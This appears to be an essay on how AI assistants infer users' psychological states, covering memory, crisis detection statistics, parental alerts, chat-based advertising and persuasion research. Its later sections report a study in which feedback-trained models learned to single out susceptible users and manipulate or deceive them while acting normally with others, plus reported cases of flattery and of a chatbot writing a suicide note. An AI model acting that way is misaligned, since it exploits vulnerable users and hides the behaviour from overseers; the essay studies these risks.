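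A remembered psychological state could work the same way. An assistant whose memory contains "User feels lonely" might recommend group tours, or treat a question about living alone as a cry for help. To measure such effects, researchers could ask it the same questions with and without that entry in memory, and have people who don't know which is which compare the answers.

Some differences in how an assistant answers different users would be welcome. If someone with depression asks about a new medicine, the assistant should consider whether it interacts with any antidepressant they take. But giving some users shorter or less accurate explanations would be hard to justify, and those users would struggle to notice because they normally see only one answer. Several of TalkTuner's participants found that they got more detailed answers when the gender setting was male. They noticed this only because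 they could change the setting and compare answers.

### When a wrong inference persists

A misreading in a single chat may do little harm, because the user can correct it or start again. If the assistant saves the misreading to memory, it can affect months of answers. Memory can also turn a correctly read state into something like a trait. Suppose an assistant saves that a user is lonely in the weeks after a move. The user makes friends by spring but never mentions it, as people rarely do. The system can use the end date of a trip to Singapore to update its memory, but it has no such date for loneliness.

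Mistakes might also build on one another. Dash and colleagues found that new memories shared more words with a user's history when that history included earlier memories, and took this as a sign that old entries may shape new ones. The evidence is weak, because a longer history will contain more matching words anyway. Still, an assistant that assumes a user is lonely may ask about it, and the answers would give it more about loneliness to save.

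Users can find and remove some of these errors, but the steps differ between assistants:

| Assistant | Where users can look | How to remove something |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Memory summary, saved memories, and sources listed under some answers | Delete the memory and the chat it came from, and remove it from any files or connected apps |
| Claude | List of topics in the settings | Edit or delete the topic; deleting the chat isn't enough |
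| Gemini | Memory summary, where available | Edit or delete it there; for information from a connected app, delete the chats and disconnect the app |

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary can leave out details and that the sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT mention a piece of information less often but doesn't delete the original source, though a user who chooses it might reasonably think the information is gone.

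An organisation can also control its members' access to their Claude memory entries. If it turns memory off, existing entries remain, but Anthropic notes that members can't view or delete them while memory is off. Claude doesn't use the entries during this period, but can use them again if the organisation turns memory back on.

These products have no such page for activations. TalkTuner showed that one is possible, and its participants gave an average of 6.1 out of 7 when asked whether they wanted to see the user model. But five of them were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred, even though the inferences covered only demographics. A dashboard that displayed "lonely: 80%" could upset people whether or not it was right.

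If users can correct psychological inferences, some will delete accurate ones, just as several of the retirement-community residents denied being lonely despite high questionnaire scores. For an assistant that plans trips and edits messages, losing an accurate inference seems much less harmful than keeping a wrong one that the user has rejected.

It may be easier to keep an inference out of memory than to remove it later. ChatGPT and Claude both offer temporary chats that don't add to memory. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a message before the user sends it, for example changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. However, even the best version's rewrites averaged only .59 in similarity of meaning to the originals, where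 1 means identical. The tool may remove some details that the assistant needs to give good advice.

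## Detecting users in distress

An assistant that inferred nothing about its users would protect their privacy, but it might help a suicidal person with a request a friend would have questioned. That risk is the main argument for letting assistants infer psychological states. The protection this inference gives users depends on how often it is correct and on what the assistant does when it detects a possible crisis.

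### Why an assistant has to notice

Suppose someone tells an assistant over several weeks that they are a burden to their family, then asks for help finding a new home for their dog by Friday. A list of rehoming charities would normally be a good answer, but after the earlier messages, the request could mean that the user is planning suicide, in which case the list would help them prepare. The user hasn't disclosed a plan, so the assistant can only recognize the risk by inferring it from the conversation.

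Real users can be hard to understand. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. One user had invented a code in which symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close they felt to it. Ash's safety classifier did not trigger when the user later wrote only in this code.

General-purpose assistants differ widely in how well they recognise a crisis. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation and a checklist for it, which three language models used to score the replies. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis. Llama 4 Maverick met 20% and had the lowest overall score.

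### Screening for depression

Suppose a company screens 10,000 users for depression and 10% of them are depressed. Its model's sensitivity and specificity are both .71, the average balanced accuracy of published depression models.

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 710 | 2,610 |
| Not flagged | 290 | 6,390 |

Only 710 of the 3,320 flags (21%) are correct, and the model misses 290 depressed users. A flag raises the chance that a user is depressed from 10% to 21%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 4%.

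For any base rate b, the share of flags that are right is

(sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

An assistant would probably do worse than this, because many of the published models were applied to interviews in which someone had asked about mood. Developers often can't do the calculation for crisis detection because, according to Li and colleagues, most evaluations of language models for this purpose don't report sensitivity and specificity at clinically relevant thresholds.

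### When the crisis is rare

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR was still using that figure in August 2026, in a report MPR News published as *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). With 900 million weekly users, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

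Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .99, far better than the depression model. Among a million users, 1,500 show these signs and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people, so only 12% of its flags are right. Across 900 million users, it would produce about 10 million flags a week and still miss 135,000 people. For half of its flags to be right, it would need a specificity of about .9986.

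In the Ash study, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen real conversations without knowing what a language model had concluded about them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its flags were right. Its specificity was .992, barely higher than the hypothetical detector's. A larger share of its flags were right mainly because the base rate was higher, at 1%, as one might expect on an app for people who want mental health support. At a base rate of 0.15%, about 15% of its flags would be right.

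Its perfect sensitivity is less certain, because with only six cases the 95% confidence interval starts at 54%. Ash itself gave crisis resources in all six conversations. Stamatis and colleagues put an upper limit of 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which Ash would fail to give them to someone at risk. Only 1% of the conversations involved such a risk, so Ash could fail in about half of those and still be within the limit. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

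### The published share also comes from a detector

OpenAI's 0.15% is an estimate from an imperfect detector. The company compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if none were suicidal. OpenAI must therefore have used a much more specific method or corrected for false alarms, but its announcement doesn't report the method's sensitivity or specificity.

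If a detector flags a share f of users, the true share is

(f − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the 0.15% were an uncorrected count from a detector with a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .999, the true share would be about 0.06%, and two-thirds of the flags would be false. If the detector instead raised few false alarms but missed many cases, the true share would be higher than 0.15%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

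Detectors can agree on most conversations and still report quite different crisis rates. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three AI judges classified the same 3,000 items and agreed on whether there was a crisis in 93% of them. But Claude flagged a crisis in 16.2% of the items, Gemini in 12.0% and GPT-5 in 10.7%.

The 0.15% figure is also based only on what people write, so it misses anyone who is planning suicide but doesn't mention it to ChatGPT, and it may include some people who are writing fiction.

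### How much error each response can tolerate

With seven false alarms for every correct flag, a response is worthwhile only if it helps a person in crisis more than seven times as much as it harms someone who isn't in one, a condition some responses easily meet.

A gentle question, such as "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?", causes a moment of awkwardness for a user who is fine. It also gives the assistant better evidence, because the user may disclose what the assistant had only inferred. In one run of the tests in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated teenage girl disclosed suicidal thoughts to four chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked her directly about suicidal intent in their first replies.

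Changing the assistant's tone seems to carry even less risk, but users may not notice the change, so they can't correct it. Models trained to sound warm made more factual errors when users expressed sadness. A user wrongly flagged as distressed might therefore get a kinder but less accurate answer about a drug dose.

A hotline number takes up one line and most people can ignore it, but its benefit is limited because the person still has to call. Grok 4.3, another of the four chatbots, gave crisis lines but validated the girl's suicidal thoughts in the same reply. A test that checked only for hotline numbers would have passed that reply.

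Restrictions can do more harm. Refusing to give instructions for self-harm is justified even when the user is probably fine, because few people need them for a good reason. Ending the conversation is harder to justify. Rein and colleagues tested one model whose filter left the user without any reply in 34% of conversations where distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning.

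Contacting someone else about a user risks the most harm, because nobody can take back the information. A false alarm could reveal a private conversation to a relative the user didn't want to tell, or frighten a parent for no reason. A flag that is right 12% of the time is too unreliable to justify that risk.

A second check can make such a step more reasonable. Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .95 look at the 11,335 flags from the million users above. They would confirm 1,215 true cases and 499 false ones, so 71% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two steps together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people, compared with 150 for the detector alone. The calculation assumes that reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the detector, though a convincing piece of fiction could fool both.

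*aipsy-judge* argues for accepting extra false alarms in a system of this kind, because a false alarm only requires a second look, while a missed case may result in a death. This is persuasive as long as reviewers can keep up, but nobody could carefully read 10 million flagged conversations a week.

### What OpenAI does now

ChatGPT's responses are graded in roughly this way. OpenAI trains it to notice signs of distress, calm the conversation, refuse requests for harmful instructions and suggest helplines. ChatGPT may also suggest a break after long use. In October 2025 the company said it was moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

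OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the strongest response for adults. A user chooses another adult, who must accept the role within a week. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves. Trained reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to have done in under an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in, without details or transcripts. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the person is experiencing.

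OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. If 1% of its users enrolled and OpenAI used the hypothetical detector, its "small team" of reviewers would have about 100,000 flags to read each week. OpenAI probably sets a much stricter threshold and so misses more people in distress.

OpenAI's published error rates mostly measure its models' replies. In October 2025 it reported that 91% of the new GPT-5's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide complied with its guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9% is not an error rate for ordinary use. Clinicians who judged replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the replies counted as errors are ones that clinicians would disagree about. These figures don't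 measure how many users in crisis the monitoring fails to flag.

### A test of parental alerts

OpenAI also sends alerts to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which it advertised as having stronger protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the watchdog group Common Sense Media, tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch.

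Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. Fowler, who took part in the project, adds in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that some of these conversations lasted half an hour or an hour. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total and says that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

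One conversation contains many prompts and needs only one alert, so two alerts in 450 prompts doesn't mean the system detected 0.4% of crises. The result for the 12 new accounts, none of which produced an alert, is more informative. If each of those conversations had a 50% chance of an alert, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The test doesn't establish whether the detector, a strict threshold or the account link was at fault. But the testers had said outright what was wrong, so the alerts failed in the easiest cases. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the institute's director said the institute recommends that teenagers not use the product for now.

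### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

An assistant can also recognise a crisis but handle it badly. Rein and colleagues found that in 35% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of these omissions were partial. In a sample of 200 conversations with a missed step, the model offered no route to human help in only 5.5%, which suggests that about 2% of recognised crises ended without one. The median model met 46% of the criteria for de-escalation. The models scored about the same whether the user was planning suicide (70.0%) or already acting (71.9%).

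Better detection would not fix most of these failures. Rein and colleagues showed models their own deficient replies beside replies that met the missing criterion. The models could usually identify the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but otherwise they tended to prefer their own. They chose the alternative more often when another model had written it than when a clinician had, so style explains some of their preference for their own replies.

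Some models also engage less when they should engage more. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, was less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of risk. Users could take this as rejection and stop looking for help.

These tests use simulated users and score what the assistant writes. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) cautions that such automated ratings don't show whether a person would find a reply supportive, seek help because of it, or be better off.

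### Sophie Rottenberg's conversations

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop, and her mother shared them with NPR. Rottenberg had mostly used it for everyday tasks such as finding recipes and editing her CV, but had also told it to act as a therapist called Harry.

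One user told ChatGPT that she was suicidal, but her parents, closest friend and human therapist did not know. According to MPR News, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a plan that included professional help, a list of emergency contacts and 988, the American crisis line. Nobody knows whether she called. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for her, but wrote one when she asked a third time.

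ChatGPT's main failures in this case were in how it responded after Rottenberg disclosed her suicidal thoughts. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, points out that ChatGPT never assessed how likely she was to attempt suicide. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, would have asked about the suicidal thoughts first, including when they had started that day and what had happened just before. Whiteside also thinks ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist.

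Inference still played a part in this. Whiteside sees shame throughout the log and says that ChatGPT neither recognised nor questioned it. When the aim is to get a suicidal user to talk to someone, understanding why they are hiding their suicidal thoughts may matter more than knowing that they have them.

OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It told NPR that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts, and that its safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide people to help.

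Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have confided in other people and might still be alive. That is plausible, but her daughter might also have told nobody. Reiley also thinks her daughter ignored the advice because so much of it came as bullet points. Her view is a reason for caution about DistressBench scores, since longer replies tended to score higher.

Trusted Contact launched 15 months after Rottenberg's death, and someone hiding their distress from their family might not switch it on. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, calls the feature a small step in the right direction. She told NPR that users can avoid it by opening another account, and that a user could feel more stressed if their chosen contact doesn't accept. She would prefer a trained person to join the conversation.

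### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in separate state courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue.

States suing OpenAI allege that it broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they accuse ChatGPT of coaching people to kill themselves or hurt others, encouraging paranoia and giving dangerous medical advice. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends.

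OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards, but that no system can be perfect. It also says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Fortune reports that the incidents in the lawsuits may all have happened before ChatGPT for Teens was released in August, but the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

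If the allegations are true, most of them describe poor responses rather than failures to detect distress. When a chatbot coaches someone towards suicide, the subject is already in the conversation, so a more sensitive detector would help only if it triggered a different response. The allegation about paranoia is less clear-cut, because a model may agree with a delusion without detecting it.

The public evidence therefore points more to poor handling than to failed inference, but the sample of cases is biased. If a user discloses suicidal thoughts and the assistant responds badly, a family or lawyer can find and quote the exchange. Cases where the assistant missed subtle signs are harder to find, because the log may contain only a cheerful answer about rehoming a dog, which nobody may ever connect with the user's death.

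### The costs of false alarms

People may trust an assistant less if it keeps treating ordinary sadness as an emergency. Someone who writes "this job is killing me" and gets a crisis hotline number may be amused the first time, but may stop mentioning work if it keeps happening. People who are suicidal have more to lose from an unwanted alert, so they have more reason to hide what they feel.

That could cancel much of the benefit of detection. Suppose fear of an alert led a fifth of the 1,500 users in the earlier example to stop mentioning suicide. The detector would then find 1,080 people instead of 1,350. The 300 who stopped mentioning it would also miss the gentle questions and hotline numbers they would have received without alerts. A company could look for this effect by introducing alerts for a random half of consenting users, giving both halves the same confidential questionnaire,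 and comparing their answers with what they told the assistant. Telling users in advance what triggers an alert and who will see it might reduce the fear.

A detector may also make more errors in some groups than in others. If specificity were .98 in one group and .99 in another, people in the first group would get false alarms twice as often, and only 6% of the flags in that group would be correct. If sensitivity were lower in one group, more of its members in crisis would get no offer of help. Models that predict depression from Facebook posts were much less accurate for Black users than for White users, but that result doesn't show which kind of error a crisis detector would make more often. A provider would have to measure both error rates in each group, using conversations that clinicians have read, including some that the detector didn't flag. At a base rate of 0.15%, clinicians would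 have to read the conversations of about 67,000 randomly chosen users in a group to find 100 who are at risk.

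## Using inferred profiles to influence people

A crisis detector whose flags are right only 12% of the time could still be very useful to someone who wanted to exploit people in crisis. If 0.15% of users are in crisis, people in crisis are about 80 times as common among flagged users as among all users. A scammer who messages someone flagged by mistake loses only the cost of the message, while a company that wants to protect users has to consider everyone it flags by mistake.

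The accuracy that an exploiter needs depends on who they are and what they want:

| Actor | Data | Accuracy needed | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider, such as a scammer or stalker | Public posts or leaked chats | Low for mass scams, high for one chosen victim | Fraud, blackmail, stalking |
| An advertiser, or an operator that builds a product on another company's model | Chats, memory, customer lists | Slightly better than chance | Purchases that people regret |
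| A provider that rewards engagement | All its users' chats and habits | None, if it can measure which replies keep people talking | Dependence on the chatbot |
| A model trained on users' approval | The conversation and any memory | Enough for exploitation to gain more approval than it loses | Flattery and deception of susceptible users |

In the last case, nobody has to intend the harm.

### An outsider with someone's posts

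Language models have made it cheap to profile strangers. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for personal facts about them. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the test set as 520 profiles labelled by hand with age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and birthplace. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time, and with three guesses its accuracy reached 95%. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human profilers and took 1/240 of the time. Neither anonymisation software nor the models' safety training prevented these inferences.

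The people who labelled the profiles presumably relied on what the users had written, so the 84.6% figure may measure agreement with a careful reader more than truth. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* also points out that a human could do the same job, and that the models only speed it up. But speed and cost matter a great deal to a scammer. When profiling someone takes an hour, only a rich victim is worth the trouble, whereas a scammer who can do it in seconds can profile everyone on a forum and then choose whom to target.

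None of the eight attributes is a psychological state. Zaman and Garimella's newer work on ChatGPT histories suggests that such facts are still much easier to infer than feelings or traits. An outsider who has only someone's posts will therefore usually learn where they live more reliably than whether they are lonely. Knowing where someone lives is enough to put a stalker's victim in danger, and it helps a scammer pose as a local bank.

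Leaked chats are more dangerous than inferred profiles because they contain disclosures, such as a user's account of an affair, that a blackmailer can use without inferring anything.

### Advertising based on chats

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear for adults on the Free and Go plans.

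According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system always uses the current conversation to choose ads. If the user has personalised ads switched on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants across several messages before the system runs an auction. OpenAI says that advertisers never see chats or memories and that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Users can turn personalisation off, or see no ads if they accept lower usage limits.

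OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, also bar ads from conversations where someone shows emotional vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness or relationship distress. The same applies to chats that show significant mental distress or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI has to detect loneliness in users' messages to apply this rule, even though the rule is meant to keep ads from exploiting it.

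The rule will miss some cases. OpenAI says that a passing reference doesn't necessarily make a chat ineligible, and the user who keeps the TV on at dinner never mentions loneliness. The rule also applies to the chat in which an ad would appear, so it doesn't by itself stop a conversation about loneliness on Monday from affecting which ad the user sees on Tuesday, when they ask about holidays.

Advertisers can also use their own information to target ads. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) describes how the news site 404 Media bought two ads to see how targeting worked. The site could write "context hints" describing conversations where an ad might be relevant, and it asked for people discussing privacy or AI. Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to its users. They can show ads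 to the people on a list only if it produces at least 25,000 matches. They can use smaller lists only to exclude people.

The minimum prevents an advertiser from singling out one person, but not from selecting a group by psychological profile. Suppose a company has 250,000 customers who use ChatGPT, predicts how lonely each one is from what they have written to the company, and uploads a list of the tenth with the highest scores. About 17% of American adults report being lonely. If the predictions correlate with loneliness at .28, as they did for older adults' telephone interviews, about 32% of the people on the list will be lonely. If the correlation is only .05, as it was for teenagers' sense of belonging, 19% will be, and the company will have gained almost nothing. OpenAI couldn't tell from the list how the company had chosen the names.

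Meta has used conversations with its assistant to personalise ads and other content since 16 December 2025. For example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups and ads for boots (Meta, 2025). The company says it doesn't use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. That list doesn't include loneliness or break-ups, although Meta may count some conversations about them as health. MacRumors (2025) reported that users could opt out only by not using the assistant, and that the change did not apply in the European Union or the United Kingdom.

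Android Authority's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* reports that Meta also planned to use people's activity outside its apps to personalise its chatbot. With such data, an assistant could draw on a profile of someone who had told it nothing about themselves.

### Rewarding engagement

A provider can profit from lonely users without identifying them. Suppose it gives half its users a version of the assistant that ends each reply with a personal question, finds that they write 5% more messages, and adopts that version for everyone. Most of the increase might come from a small group of lonely people, but the provider would see only the average. It doesn't need a classifier to label anyone lonely, so the weak correlations reported for loneliness don't protect these users.

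Advertising strengthens the incentive to prolong conversations because longer ones have more room for ads. After Meta's announcement, an expert told Roytburg (2025) that the next step would be chatbots designed to keep people talking. OpenAI says that it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts trust ahead of revenue. Under its placement rules, a chat showing unhealthy dependence should bring in no advertising money. But the same user's chats about recipes and holidays still can, and a provider that sells subscriptions also benefits when people find it hard to leave.

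Users with more attachment anxiety tend to be more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT. An assistant trained to maximise engagement might therefore learn to give these users the reassurance they want, even if nobody had measured their attachment style.

### A model that learns to exploit its users

Even a company that wants only satisfied users could produce an exploitative model. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give replies similar to those that earned a reward. If the reward is a thumbs-up from the user, the model may learn to be helpful, but it may also learn to flatter or deceive people who respond well to that.

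Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this in settings that resembled ordinary assistant use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This behaviour is hard to notice, because a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

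The experiment used simulated users and simulated feedback. It is good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but weak evidence of how often this happens with real people. Simulated users may reveal their susceptibility much more clearly than people do.

A simple calculation shows why that matters. Let p be the probability that a user is susceptible, given what they have written. Suppose manipulation gains G in reward if the user is susceptible and loses L if not. It pays on average only if

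p × G > (1 − p) × L

If 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, and a model detected them with a sensitivity and specificity of .71, only about 5% of the users it picked out would be susceptible. Manipulating everyone it picked out would produce a net gain only if the gain from each correct pick were more than 20 times the loss from each wrong one. With a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .99, about 65% would be susceptible, and manipulation would produce a net gain even if the gain from each correct pick were only slightly more than half the loss from each wrong one. Poor inference therefore makes this kind of targeting less likely to emerge, but it doesn't protect users who say outright that they believe everything the assistant tells them.

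Evidence from a deployed system suggests that users' approval can distort training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company later said a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. The flattery was widespread, however, so the episode doesn't show that the model had learned to pick out susceptible users.

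### Do personality-matched ads work better?

An accurate profile helps influence someone only if it leads to a message that works on them. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had models from the GPT-3 family write messages for particular kinds of people, then tested the messages on 1,788 participants. For example, they asked for one iPhone ad "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants judged which ad was more effective, then filled in a Big Five questionnaire.

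The table shows how many standard deviations the preference for the matching ad rose when the trait rose by one standard deviation:

| Trait | First study (120 people) | Repeat (471 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .36 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .20 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .29 |
| Agreeableness | −.17 | .00 |

The effects for the first three traits were statistically significant in both studies but smaller in the larger one. In the repeat, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads, and told others that the AI had also tailored the ads to different personalities. Neither statement made a significant difference, so a simple label may do little to protect people.

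The results were weaker when participants said how much they would pay. In a preregistered study of 320 people who each saw only one version of a message, those who saw a matching version rated it more persuasive. But they weren't willing to pay significantly more for the phone or donate significantly more to a politician.

The final study came closest to real advertising. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured months earlier, and had ChatGPT write each of them an ad based on their most extreme trait. People who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more (95% interval about $5 to $230) than people who first saw a generic one. When they compared each person's answers to both ads, the difference was $58. Neither comparison found a significant difference for Nike trainers.

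Nobody in that study received an ad written for someone else's personality, so the match may not explain the whole gain for Rome. An ad that promises a weekend without schedules may simply be livelier than a generic list of sights. The earlier studies avoid this problem because they tested whether different people preferred different ads.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a similar pattern with political ads that had run on Facebook. A language model scored the ads by how much they should appeal to people high in openness, and participants found an ad more persuasive when its score was closer to their own openness. Like most of the results from Matz and colleagues, this concerns how persuasive people thought a message was, not whether it changed what they believed or did.

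These studies also provide little evidence about exploiting distress. Matz and colleagues left out neuroticism because they expected ads aimed at calm people to also appeal to anxious people. They didn't test messages aimed at depressed or lonely people.

### Do personal data help a chatbot win arguments?

Research on political persuasion has mostly used demographic facts and opinions instead of psychological profiles. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold debates of about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

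When GPT-4 had personal data about participants, the odds that they moved further towards their opponent's view were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such data. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it. The 81% difference combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal data, although it attracted attention as evidence for the power of personalised AI.

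Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was also significant, with a p-value of .04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) replaced that figure with .07 in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The estimated increase in the odds is 49%, with a 95% interval from −3% to 128%. Excluding cases where the two versions are equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the data would be more persuasive about 60% of the time, with an interval of 49% to 69%, so the data may help a good deal or not at all.

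*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a model tried to persuade them in conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation for it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that came with this kind of information. In the third, they trained a separate model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. The second and third methods also used facts such as age, gender, education, ideology and party.

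On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
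| Holding a conversation instead of showing a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, which were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. At least in politics, a chatbot that misleads everyone in the same way may therefore be more dangerous than one that tailors its arguments to each person.

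The experiment measured how much personal data adds to what someone reveals in a chat lasting several minutes. The models without personal data also talked with the participants, who could explain their views, so the 0.43 points shouldn't be taken as the total value of knowing one's audience. The experiment also didn't test personality, loneliness or distress, which might matter more for a purchase than for an opinion on taxation.

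None of these experiments covers the full chain from text to inferred profile to influence. Participants supplied their personal data directly, by filling in questionnaires or explaining their opinions:

| Study | What the model knew | Effect of knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, final study | One measured personality trait | $58 more for a trip to Rome, no clear effect for trainers |
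| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | 49% higher odds of persuasion, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, sometimes also demographic and political facts | 0.43 points out of 100 |

### Is weak inference a protection?

Sceptics argue that inferred profiles are too inaccurate to make much difference to persuasion, and for personality-matched ads the numbers support them. If a predicted trait affects someone's response only through the trait itself, the expected effect of matching is the effect for the measured trait multiplied by the accuracy of the prediction:

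effect with inferred trait = effect with measured trait × r

In the larger ad study, the effect for extraversion was .29. The table shows what would be left of it with scores inferred from different kinds of text:

| Source of the extraversion score | r with questionnaire | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chat that covertly probes for personality | .54 | .16 |
| Facebook posts (average for all five traits) | .29 | .08 |
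| Chat with an ordinary assistant | .09 | .03 |

An effect of .03 is close to zero. The calculation could underestimate the effect if a model detects preferences that the questionnaire misses, such as a taste for jokes. But an advertiser could usually learn more from the topic of the chat than from a weak estimate of personality. For example, if someone asks for hotels in Rome, an advertiser can show them an ad about Rome without knowing how extraverted they are.

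One reply is that small gains add up. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) says ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, though not all of them see ads. Suppose personalisation raises the share of people who buy a product from 1% to 1.02%. If 100 million people see the ad, that is 20,000 extra sales, which a company might well find worthwhile.

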